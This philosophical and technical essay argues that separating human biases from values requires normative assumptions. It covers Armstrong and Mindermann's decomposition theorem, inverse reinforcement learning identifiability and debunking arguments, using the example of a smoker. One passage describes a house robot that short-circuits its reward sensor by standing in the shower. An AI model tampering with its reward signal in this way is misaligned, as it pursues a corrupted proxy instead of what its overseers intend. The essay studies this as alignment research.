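# Why separating human biases from human values requires normative assumptions

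## The problem of telling a mistake from a preference

People's choices depend both on what they value and on the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Anyone who wants to serve a person's values, but has only that person's choices and statements to go on, has to separate the values from the mistakes. For example, a man may smoke every day but tell his doctor, and anyone else who brings it up, that he wishes he could quit.

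A man smokes every day but says he regrets it and wants to quit. On the weakness reading, he values his health more than smoking but is too weak to act on it, and his regret is sincere. On the preference reading, he values smoking more than the health he loses by it, so he is doing what he wants, and he talks about quitting because people expect smokers to. A friend who believes the weakness reading might hide his cigarettes, while a friend who believes the preference reading would leave him alone.

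The example comes from machine learning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) used it in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to warn that a model can predict such a man's behavior well and still fail to identify what he values. His situation is common. According to *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of survey data by the CDC, the US public health agency, 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit, 53.3% tried, and only 8.8% succeeded. ODPHP, the federal office for disease prevention, puts the share who tried in 2024 at 54.9%, adjusted for age, and counts stopping for a single day as a try. One would expect a one-day stop both from a man who wants to quit but keeps giving in and from a man who is keeping up appearances.

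### Values, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the problem precisely. They start with the agent's policy, a full description of what it does in every situation, including ones that have not come up yet. The smoker's policy covers his cigarette after breakfast, what he would do if the price doubled, and what he answers when his doctor asks. What he says about quitting is also part of the policy, because talking is a kind of behavior.

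The man's policy comes from a reward function and a planner, neither of which anyone observes. The reward function represents what he values as a numerical score for each action in each situation. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. His biases, forgetfulness and weaknesses are part of the planner, while the reward function contains only what he cares about. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *π*, written *p*(*R*) = *π*. A pair (*p*, *R*) that produces the man's actual policy is called a decomposition of it.

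Two decompositions can produce the same policy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a cigarette gives the man 2 units of pleasure today and that not smoking scores 0. On the weakness reading, the later harm to his health matters to him at 5 units, so the cigarette scores 2 − 5 = −3. A planner that included everything would not have him smoke, but his includes only today's +2, so he smokes. On the preference reading, the same harm matters to him at 1 unit, so the cigarette scores 2 − 1 = +1, and a planner that includes everything also has him smoke. He can also say the same things on both readings. On the first, his planner has him answer honestly when someone asks, and on the second, his reward function gives a small weight to other people's approval.

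In the literature, "regret" by itself means the amount of value an agent loses by following one policy instead of the best one. Each cigarette the man smokes therefore adds 3 units of regret under the weakness reading and none under the preference reading. Both decompositions fit everything he does, but only the first implies that he is making a mistake.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work backwards through this scheme and infer a reward function from observed behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey it together with an older branch of econometrics that has the same aim. They contrast it with imitation learning, which copies a policy without inferring the reward behind it. A system that imitated the smoker would learn to reach for a cigarette after breakfast. That is no use to someone who wants to help him or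 to know what he would welcome in a new situation. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Working backwards requires a model of the planner, though, and both of the fields that Rawat and Rust describe assume that the planner is rational. On this assumption, people choose so as to maximize their expected reward, given what they believe about the consequences. This commits an observer to explaining the smoker's behavior as a preference before looking at him. A milder assumption is that people are noisily rational (also called Boltzmann-rational): they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and their errors are random rather than systematic. This hardly helps with the smoker, because random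 errors should go in both directions and he smokes every day. Evans and colleagues point out more generally that if a systematic bias keeps someone from choosing an option he prefers, an observer who expects only random error may conclude that he never preferred it.

Builders of AI systems face the same difficulty whenever they learn from users. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, observe that methods for aligning AI systems with human wishes typically treat what users do as a reliable proxy for what they prefer. One such method trains language models directly on people's choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh one another's interests in simple games, is more optimistic. It concludes that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, in fine detail, and that richer models of how agents reason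 should extend the approach. But such a model is a planner, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

### Setting aside a moral judgment because of its cause

Philosophers do much the same thing with moral judgments. A debunking argument claims that a judgment deserves less trust because of what caused it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about everything from color to religion, and all of them move from an explanation of a mental state to a negative verdict on it. In ethics the explanation may be evolutionary, as in the arguments that Kahane (2011) examines in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, or it may be another finding about what a moral belief depends on, which Yeo also considers in *The Scope and Limits of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*. Suppose a woman thinks it worse to walk past a drowning stranger than to ignore an appeal on behalf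 of a dying stranger abroad, and a psychologist shows that physical distance drives her judgment. The debunker sets the judgment aside because distance is a morally irrelevant factor, meaning a feature that influences a moral judgment but, on some moral view, should not. In the terms used for the smoker, the debunker has put distance into her planner. Someone who thinks that people owe more to those near them would put it into her reward function, and would not see the psychologist's result as a reason to doubt her judgment. Critics of common intuitions about trolley cases, in which a bystander can sacrifice one person to save several, argue the same way as the debunker.

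### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that behavior alone never determines what is a value and what is a mistake, so anyone who draws the line relies on a further assumption. This is easily confused with the strong claim that the assumption is normative, meaning that it is a view about what counts as an error and not merely another fact about human psychology.

The natural reply to the weak claim is to collect more behavior, and the economist Bryan Caplan offers a test of this kind. His "Gun-to-the-Head Test" is whether a change in incentives alone would change what a person does. If it would, the person was able to act differently all along and preferred not to. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) defends something close to the preference reading for alcoholics. He argues that they have an unusually strong taste for alcohol, and that they profess a desire to change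 because doing so deflects social and legal sanctions. He allows that a model of inner conflict might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, a case closer to the smoker's. As evidence that incentives can change behavior, he cites research in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs gave them up for a moderate payment.

Now suppose that the smoker stops at gunpoint. This shows that he can stop, which is consistent with the weakness reading. That reading gives him a planner that counts only today's consequences, and the gunman's penalty would come today. In the numbers above, an immediate penalty of 100 outweighs a pleasure of 2 under either planner, so he would stop in both cases. The test separates what a person can do from what he cannot, but it doesn't separate preferences from mistakes within what he can do. One failed test doesn't establish a general result. The general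 case for the weak claim rests on a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann about an observer who already knows the whole policy.

That proof does not settle the strong claim, and the term "normative assumption" can mislead here. Armstrong and Mindermann use it for an assumption about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as reasoning well, that cannot be derived from observed behavior. An assumption about which rewards are likely might be purely psychological, such as that most people care a good deal about their health. Somebody could accept that behavior alone is never enough, add that psychological assumption, and deny taking any view on how people ought to reason.

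Suppose psychologists worked out exactly what happens in the smoker's mind and found that craving crowds out all thought of next year. An opponent of the strong claim will say that this fact settles whether his smoking is a mistake. A defender will answer that it explains the smoking without making it a mistake, since falling in love also crowds out thoughts of next year and few people call it an error on that account. Calling the smoking a mistake requires a further premise, for instance that choices made in such a state count for less. The opponent can reply that "what he values" might simply mean what he would choose after calm thought with the facts in front of him, which is an empirical matter. This is a good reply, but it moves the argument to whether one should accept that definition, and it is not obvious that choosing a definition of value is a purely theoretical matter.

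People can agree on many of the facts about a heavy drinker and still disagree about whether he has a disease or a preference for drink. In 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked Caplan's article. He described an alcoholic who gets sober, attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges after one very bad day, and is so ashamed that he attempts suicide. Alexander thought it close to paranoid to treat all this as cover for a taste for drink. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replied that disease is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers offer it without experiencing it as deception. The two therefore disagree partly about a psychological fact, how far the drinker means what he says. But Caplan also grants that people often wish they had different preferences and often feel remorse. He denies that this turns a preference into a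 disease, pointing out that Judas felt remorse too and that it does not follow that Judas was sick.

Caplan holds as a principle that if a person does something, he either wanted to do it or had to do it, and that there is no third possibility. This rules out by definition a man who could have refrained from drinking but drank by mistake, so it leaves no room for weakness of will. Caplan argues in his original article that psychiatric diagnoses are normative judgments about other people's preferences, and that only ethical reasoning could resolve disputes about them, if anything could. This is close to the strong claim, applied to his opponents. If that claim is true, it also applies to Caplan, because calling the drinking a preference is a normative judgment too.

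The two claims therefore need different evidence. Proofs and experiments about what a learner can infer from choices bear on the weak claim, and most of the machine learning work is of this type. The strong claim needs cases where people agree about the behavior and the psychology behind it but still disagree about whether anyone made an error. Disputes over retirement savings and moral judgments come closer to meeting this requirement. If a new psychological fact ended such a disagreement, and this did not depend on a shared view of what counts as an error, that would count against the strong claim.

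### Thin and thick assumptions

Even if the strong claim is true, it might not matter much in practice. That depends on how contentious the assumptions are. Some are thin, meaning that nearly everyone accepts them. One example is that the order of two questions should not change a person's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift with the order of questions, and they call such differences trivial. "Trivial" is already a verdict about what ought to matter, but hardly anyone would contest it. If the smoker says that he wants to quit when the question comes first, and that he does not when it follows a question about how much he enjoys smoking, most people would agree that something has gone wrong. (The assumption does not settle which of his answers is the right one.)

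Other assumptions are thick, meaning that people who have thought hard about them disagree. One is that harming by action is no worse than harming by omission. Someone might judge it worse to poison a rival than to withhold the antidote from a rival who has swallowed poison by accident. People who accept the assumption will see this judgment as a bias, while those who reject it will see the correct use of an ordinary moral distinction. No number of further judgments from the same person would settle that disagreement.

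The smoker's case involves at least two thick assumptions. One is about whether his health at seventy should matter as much to him now as his pleasure this morning. The other is about whether what a person says on reflection outranks what he does. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, on whose work Caplan builds, thought it does not. He used "Actions speak louder than words" as a principle for explaining the conduct of both the mentally ill and the healthy. A designer who programs a machine to give the man's stated wishes more weight than his smoking disagrees with Szasz, perhaps without realizing that the question is disputed.

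The line between thin and thick assumptions is not sharp. Even the assumption about question order has exceptions. If the doctor asks the smoker about his grandchildren first, he may give a better answer about quitting, because the earlier question reminded him of something he cares about.

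## An agent whose every choice is known

A friend sees only some of what the smoker does, but Armstrong and Mindermann imagined an observer who knows his whole policy and how the world responds to each of his actions. This observer can already predict every choice the smoker will make, so if his values remain ambiguous, a lack of data can't be the reason.

They describe the man's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time, but without its reward function. The model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a starting situation, and the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. Nothing in it makes one outcome better than another until a reward function adds scores between −1 and 1. A situation can include its own history, so the man's choice today can depend on what he did yesterday.

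The man's planner has an output for every reward function, so it covers what he would have done if he had valued other things. Nobody observes this, and his policy doesn't include it, because the policy covers only what he would do in every possible situation with the values he has.

### A planner for every reward

According to the first half of Theorem 1, for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. It uses a planner that returns *π* whatever reward function it receives. If *π* is the smoker's policy, then (*p*, *R*) is a decomposition of it for any *R*. He might value his health above everything, or cigarettes above everything, or care only about the weather, and in each case this planner leads from those values to exactly what he does.

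The second half starts from the planner. For every planner *p* and every policy *π* that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. This is true by the definition of "can produce", but it means in practice that an observer who begins by choosing a planner will find a reward function that matches the man's behavior, unless no reward function would make that planner produce it. Knowing the whole policy therefore rules out a few planners but no reward functions.

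An observer is free to exclude planners like the one in the proof, on the grounds that a man who would do the same things whatever he valued isn't pursuing his values at all, even badly. That description seems right to me. But excluding such planners is already an assumption about planners, and it turns out not to help.

### Sixty-four planners

For example, suppose the smoker is only ever alone or in company, and in each situation he can smoke or not. He then has four possible policies: always smoke, never smoke, smoke only when alone, and smoke only in company. The observer knows that he always smokes. Suppose also that there are only three candidate reward functions, and that the observer initially considers them equally likely.

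| Reward function | What he values | Best policy | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*₁ | Smoking, wherever he is | Always smoke | Never smoke |
| *R*₂ = −*R*₁ | Not smoking, wherever he is | Never smoke | Always smoke |
| *R*₃ | Smoking when alone, not smoking in company | Smoke only when alone | Smoke only in company |

A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the three reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Those that assign "always smoke" to *R*₁ can assign any policy to *R*₂ and *R*₃, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 of them. The same count holds for *R*₂ and for *R*₃. If all 64 planners are equally likely, each reward function had a 16 in 64 chance of producing the observed policy, so each keeps its initial probability of 1/3.

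Excluding the planners that ignore their input does not change the proportion. There are four of these, one for each policy, and only one returns the observed policy, "always smoke". For any given reward function, 15 of the remaining 60 planners return the observed policy, which is again one in four.

The general rule behind the count is a formula that Armstrong and Mindermann give for the probability of a policy, given a reward function:

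P(*π* | *R*) = Σ P(*π* | *R*, *p*) P(*p*), summed over all planners *p*.

In the example, the first factor is 1 if the planner leads from *R* to *π* and 0 if it doesn't. The sum therefore adds up the prior weights, P(*p*), of all the planners that lead from these values to this behavior. An observer needs this sum to learn about *R* from *π*, and it is undefined without P(*p*). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

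Suppose the observer thinks the man may well be good at getting what he wants. She puts half of her prior weight on the perfect planner, which returns the best policy for every reward function, and spreads the other half evenly over all 64 planners. "Always smoke" is the best policy only for *R*₁, so *R*₁ gets the full 0.5 from the perfect planner plus a quarter of the remaining 0.5, for a total of 0.625. *R*₂ and *R*₃ get 0.125 each. These add up to 0.875, so the probability that the man likes smoking (*R*₁) rises from 1/3 to 0.625/0.875, or about 0.71.

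Another observer might split all her weight evenly between the perfect planner and a perfectly perverse one, which returns the worst policy for every reward function. *R*₁ gets 0.5, because a perfect planner with a taste for smoking always smokes. *R*₂ also gets 0.5, because a perverse planner with a taste for not smoking does the same. *R*₃ gets nothing, since always smoking is neither the best nor the worst policy for it. The observer therefore gives equal weight to the claim that he wants to smoke and the claim that he wants the opposite.

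The man behaved identically in all of these calculations, and the observers began with the same view of his likely values. They reached different conclusions only because they made different assumptions about planners. Spreading probability evenly over all 64 planners is also an assumption, because it amounts to the view that a man's values have no systematic influence on what he does.

Hardly anyone would take the perverse planner seriously, because people do not generally pursue what they consider the worst outcome. But that belief could not have come from watching this man, since his behavior fits the perverse planner perfectly. So, in line with the weak claim, the observer needs something besides the man's behavior to rule that planner out.

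### Acting without knowing the reward

If an observer can't tell *R*₁ from *R*₂, a bound on regret limits how good any course of action can be under both. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a machine whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If the robot knew that the shower reading was false, it would do something else. But if any kind of fault is possible, the reading it gets for baking cakes might be the false one, and the shower might really be as good as it seems.

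Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof pairs each reward function *r* with its mirror image, 1 − *r*. For every combination of true rewards and sensor faults, a mirrored combination gives the robot the same readings, so the robot behaves the same way in both. If it earns *G* over *t* steps under one reward function, it therefore earns *t* − *G* under the other. In the case with the widest gap between the best possible total, *M*, and the worst, *m*, the robot's regret is *M* − *G*. In the mirrored case, the best possible total is *t* − *m*, so its regret is (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest regret any policy could have, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

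Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people, with the unknown planner replacing the unknown sensor fault. Whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes the helper's regret at least half the worst possible, and by Theorem 1 the man's behavior can't rule that reward function out. Suppose a friend decides each day, for ten days, whether to hide the man's cigarettes. If he wants to smoke, each day with cigarettes is worth 1 to him and each day without is worth 0. If he wants not to, the values are reversed. A friend who hides them on three days has a regret of 3 if the man wants to smoke and 7 if he wants not to. The best the friend can guarantee is a regret of 5, by hiding them on five days, which is hardly helpful in either case.

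This is a worst-case result that depends on allowing every possible reward and every possible fault or planner. Everitt and colleagues say it is unsurprising, because with no limits on the faults, the readings have effectively no connection to the truth. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, thought it added little to the earlier theorem, since the planner just replaces the fault. The reviewer thought the paper's real novelty was its argument that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the problem. Another reviewer doubted the practical significance, writing that ambiguity in the reward function was already well known and that existing methods still perform nearly well enough.

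I think the second reviewer's point is correct for the usual application, in which a machine learns a task from someone who is good at it. If the aim is to reproduce an expert's driving, any reward function that reproduces the driving is good enough. The point doesn't hold for the friend with the cigarettes, because *R*₁ and *R*₂ reproduce the man's behavior equally well but lead to opposite ways of treating him.

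Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers should state how the readings relate to the truth. They propose assuming that some situations are free of faults, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that only a limited number of others are faulty. They also considered assuming that the readings are always nearly right, but all of their examples violate that assumption. One could make a similar proposal for people, and trust what the smoker chooses when he is rested and has the facts. But engineers can check a sensor against what it is supposed to measure, whereas nobody can check those choices against the smoker's values, so trusting them needs some other justification.

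### Why more environments do not help

Researchers knew long before Theorem 1 that many reward functions fit the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish their problem from two older ones, both taken from work by Amin and Singh. One is a harmless ambiguity about units. Doubling every score in a reward function, or adding 10 to all of them, keeps the order of preference the same, so the best choices don't change.

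The other ambiguity arises when an observer has seen the agent in too few environments. Suppose a commuter has two roads home and always takes the one that is both faster and prettier. His choice doesn't show which of these he cares about. If he moves to a town where the faster road is uglier, his choice there will show it. An observer who knows that the commuter chooses optimally can resolve all such cases by seeing him in enough varied environments. Only the choice of units will then remain.

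This works because the observer knows the planner. If she doesn't, a new environment only adds situations to the policy, and Theorem 1 still applies to the longer policy. If the smoker in the example also has a third situation, such as being on holiday, he has 8 possible policies and there are 8³ = 512 planners. For each of the three reward functions, 64 of these planners, or one in eight, produce the policy he follows. If all planners are equally likely, observing his policy still doesn't change the probabilities of the reward functions.

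The ambiguity remains even if a planner must follow a single rule everywhere, rather than behaving arbitrarily from one environment to the next. The perverse planner meets this requirement. Minimizing −*R* is the same as maximizing *R* in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish a perfect planner with *R* from a perverse planner with −*R*.

Experiments can separate particular readings of a person, though. On the weakness reading, the man values the pleasure of smoking at 2 units and minds the harm to his health at 5, but his planner leaves out whatever comes later. If the harm came on the same day, he would stop. On the preference reading, he minds the harm at only 1 unit, so he would go on smoking. If he does stop, the original preference reading is wrong, but a revised version fits, in which he minds harm today at 5 units and harm in old age at 1, and is mistaken about neither.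 The observer learned something from the experiment because she had already narrowed the possibilities to two decompositions. Once she allows the third, the readings disagree again, this time about whether it is an error to care less about one's old age.

### What one can prove after choosing a planner

Recent work on identifiability (how far behavior determines the reward function behind it) mostly starts by fixing the planner. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, relies on at least some players being approximately optimal. Even then, observing one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to recover a player's exact reward, so the goal is instead to find a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behavior.

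The sharpest results concern a single agent who is noisily rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents the central theorem, which goes back to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. The theorem assumes that the probability of each action grows exponentially with its total value, including future rewards. It also assumes that the observer knows how the world responds to actions and knows the discount factor, which is how much a unit of reward tomorrow is worth today. Under these assumptions, behavior determines the reward function except for one kind of change, which doesn't affect any choice.

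Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the change gives the man 3 extra units of reward on any day that begins with a pack of cigarettes in the house. It also subtracts 2.7 units today for any action that leaves a pack in the house for tomorrow. Tomorrow's 3 units are worth 2.7 today, so the two amounts cancel out and he has no reason to act differently. In symbols, one can add Φ(*s*) − *β*E[Φ(*s*′)] to the reward, where Φ is any bounded score for situations, *β* is the discount factor, *s* is the present situation and *s*′ is the next one. According to the theorem, two reward functions lead to the same behavior exactly when they differ by a term of this form, so no amount of data on behavior lets an observer tell them apart.

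Econometricians remove the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation, usually at zero. Kang shows that this is enough to recover all the other rewards. If the man skips his morning cigarette one day in ten, he is nine times as likely to smoke as not. Ignoring the future, smoking must then be worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than not smoking, so its reward is about 2.2 if the reward for not smoking is fixed at 0. When the future matters, the same comparison gives the differences in total value between actions. The fixed reward then provides an equation for the value of each situation, and subtracting the value of the future from an action's total value leaves its reward.

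Machine learning researchers have tried to avoid fixing a reward by hand. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, they train a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from an imitator's. They build the loan-like term into the classifier, hoping that training will separate this term from the true reward. Kang finds that even perfect training in a world without chance yields only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which the observer could have computed directly. Deriving a reward from that logarithm requires further conditions, including that the reward depends on the situation and not on the action.

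The observer doesn't always need the exact reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the reward functions the theorem leaves possible agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the world and the discount factor stay the same. For such comparisons, she could use the logarithm of the man's choice probabilities as the reward. She needs the exact reward only for other questions, such as what would be best for him if the consequences of his actions changed.

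These results are strong, but they all depend on the planner. If the man were noisily perverse, with the probability of each action falling as its value rises, the same nine mornings in ten would give smoking a score of −2.2. The 2025 paper notes that a noisily rational planner can account for any policy that gives every action some chance, which is an instance of the second half of Theorem 1. The method will therefore always return a reward function, and a perfect fit is no evidence that the man is noisily rational. The paper cautions that if he isn't, the recovered reward may not be his. The theorem also takes the discount factor as given, although much of the disagreement about the smoker is over how much the future should count.

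Researchers who use the same formula can disagree about which choices are errors. In the econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey, a rational person's behavior looks random only because the observer cannot see his momentary preferences. In these models, a man who skips one cigarette in ten didn't feel like smoking that one. Armstrong and Mindermann class noisy rationality as a form of suboptimal planning, so for them the skipped cigarette is a mistake by a man who wanted to smoke. In one version of inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for varying his behavior, so he wants to skip a cigarette now and then. Kang proves that the hidden-preference model and the variety model, with suitable units, generate identical behavior, so no record of the man's choices could show which of the two is right.

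An assumption about how someone chooses may still leave out what he believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems that choose optimally by their own model of the world, and assumes the observer knows the score they are trying to maximize. In one example, a medical system picks between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the observed data, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The system then treats patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper constructs two models of the disease that both match the data exactly. For these new patients, one model has B working for 80% and A for 20%, while the other has A working for 80% and B for 40%. The observer knows the system's goal and that it chooses optimally, but she can't predict which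 treatment it will choose without knowing which model it uses.

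## Choosing the simplest explanation

A planner that always seeks out the worst option looks contrived. Scientists typically avoid contrived explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits the data. Suppose a sequence begins 2, 4, 6, 8. Infinitely many rules produce these four numbers and then continue differently. If every continuation were equally likely, the four numbers would not help predict the fifth. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning generalize this point by showing that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other. Someone who gives more weight to simple rules can still predict that the fifth number is 10.

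If the same remedy worked for the smoker, it would cast serious doubt on the strong claim. An observer of his behavior needs prior weights for planners, and a general preference for simplicity would supply them without any view about how people ought to reason. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked how much the observer could infer with such a preference. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Under the usual conversion of lengths into probabilities, each extra bit halves the weight, so an explanation 10 bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth as much.

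### Three degenerate pairs

A degenerate pair is a decomposition that reproduces the man's behavior exactly but reveals nothing useful about what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three from his policy, *π*.

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | His mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (*p*_π, 0) | Returns *π* whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | None |
| Greedy: (*p*_g, *R*_π) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever *π* has him do, 0 for anything else | None |
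| Anti-greedy: (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever *π* has him do, 0 for anything else | Everything he does |

Under the indifferent pair, the smoker cares about nothing, so any way of treating him is as good as any other. Under the greedy pair, he wants to smoke after breakfast and to tell his doctor that he wishes he could quit, so a helper should never interfere. Under the anti-greedy pair, he always does what he would rather avoid, so a helper should try to stop whatever he is about to do.

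All three are nearly as simple as any decomposition could be. Suppose the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, takes 1,000,000 bits. A program for the indifferent pair can start with the program for this simplest pair and apply that pair's planner to its reward function to get the man's policy. It then adds a planner that returns this policy for every reward function, and a reward function that is always zero. These steps take very little code. If they take 200 bits in total, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

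The program for the greedy pair also starts by recovering the policy. It then needs a reward function that returns 1 if an action matches the one the policy prescribes and 0 if it doesn't. It also needs the greedy planner, which in most programming languages is a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two more minus signs, which cancel out because the action with the lowest reward under −*R*_π is the one with the highest reward under *R*_π.

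### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the decomposition that most people would accept, while every other decomposition takes millions of characters. In that language, a preference for short programs would give the right answer. Switching between two languages changes the complexity of any decomposition by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the choice of language a big open question. They show that an unlucky choice can make AIXI, an idealized agent that favors simple hypotheses, misbehave drastically.

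Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by restricting the languages. They consider the conversions that turn any compatible pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, and the conversion that reverses the signs of a pair. A language is *c*-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than *c* bits, and reasonable if *c* is a number that "we feel is intuitively low enough". The proof is then a single conversion of the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one, which is at most *c* bits longer than the minimum.

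The appeal to intuition is a weakness, but probably not a serious one. Ordinary programming languages have loops, comparisons and minus signs, so the conversions are short in all of them. The rigged language fails the test, and its designer would have had to know in advance which of the man's actions were mistakes. Choosing that language would mean making a normative assumption without stating it.

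### Reversing the signs

Any decomposition can be reversed by negating both its planner and its reward function, as in the anti-greedy pair. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so (−*p*, −*R*) produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*). In a *c*-reasonable language, the reversal adds at most *c* bits. Reversing twice restores the original, so the original is also at most *c* bits longer than its reversal.

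If we reverse the weakness reading, the man dislikes the experience of smoking by 2 units, welcomes the damage to his lungs by 5, and has a planner that seeks out whatever is worst today. He still smokes, but a helper who accepted this reading would bring him more cigarettes.

A gap of *c* bits can still matter, since even 10 extra bits reduce an explanation's weight about a thousandfold. But nothing guarantees that the gap favors the sensible explanation. A route planner that maximizes benefit is about as long as one that minimizes cost, and whether the number inside the program stands for a benefit or a cost is a matter of interpretation. To fix the sign, the observer must still make the modest assumption that people mostly pursue what they value, which doesn't follow from a preference for simplicity.

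Researchers who tried to infer rewards in practice had to make the same assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) starts by assuming that a demonstrator plans in "the same" way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed version, so it also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

A related symmetry appears in attempts to measure intelligence. The Legg-Hutter measure scores an agent by the rewards it earns across many environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extended it to punishments. They proved that if the programming language used to measure simplicity has certain symmetries, the scores are symmetric around zero, and an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero. This symmetry also depends on a condition that somebody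 has to impose on the language.

### Is the intended decomposition more complex?

The results so far are proven, but they don't establish how complex the intended decomposition is, meaning the one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational. Suppose, using the made-up numbers above, that the intended decomposition is the simplest, at 1,000,000 bits. If the indifferent pair takes 200 bits more, the intended decomposition gets 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight, and choosing the simplest explanation gives the right answer. If the intended decomposition instead takes 1,010,000 bits, the indifferent pair is at least 9,800 bits shorter and gets at least 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as much weight.

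Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the second case is closer to the truth, and they conjecture that the complexity of the intended decomposition is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they think anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem already. In the version they first submitted, they assumed something similar in a theorem. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), now NeurIPS, objected that this assumption was strong and unjustified, but found their reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

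One of their arguments for the conjecture is based on how much detail a bias contains. They cite an experiment in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Nearly everyone regards this effect, called anchoring, as an error because the digits have nothing to do with the goods. But identifying the error doesn't yet provide a decomposition. Suppose a woman would pay $25 for a box of chocolates if her number ended in 80, and $15 if it ended in 10. The intended decomposition has to include what the chocolates are worth to her and how strongly the digits affect her in particular, and to account for the effect apparently being stronger for chocolate than for wine. Other biases require the same kind of detail in every situation she might face.

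Another division of the same data, the greedy pair, avoids all this. On this division, she wants to pay more when her number is higher, and she makes no mistake. It therefore describes everything she would do without any separate information about errors. We reject it because we assume the digits are irrelevant to the value of chocolate, which the prices she offers don't establish.

Disagreement about what is rational also supports the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for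 one side. A decomposition of the smoker's policy would therefore contain information about whoever produced it, including their culture and what they had recently heard. His policy doesn't contain that information, so adding it should make the program longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining argument is that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behavior, although people have thought about rationality for thousands of years. Philosophers have proposed reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they agree, but its details are vague and disputed. Economists' assumption that people are rational can imply that someone who failed to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call the lack of a successful procedure indicative but not proof. It is weak evidence, because people were looking for a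 procedure they could state and defend rather than the shortest program that generates a person's behavior, and no general method for finding shortest programs exists.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that this reasoning would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists try to explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, and they too have degenerate pairs to choose from. The universe might begin as an empty void, with a single law that everything in its history then happens. Or its initial conditions might already contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, because each can generate the history from it. The true laws and conditions are also complex, they contain information about what would have happened under other conditions,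 and physicists haven't fully found them. Even so, few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

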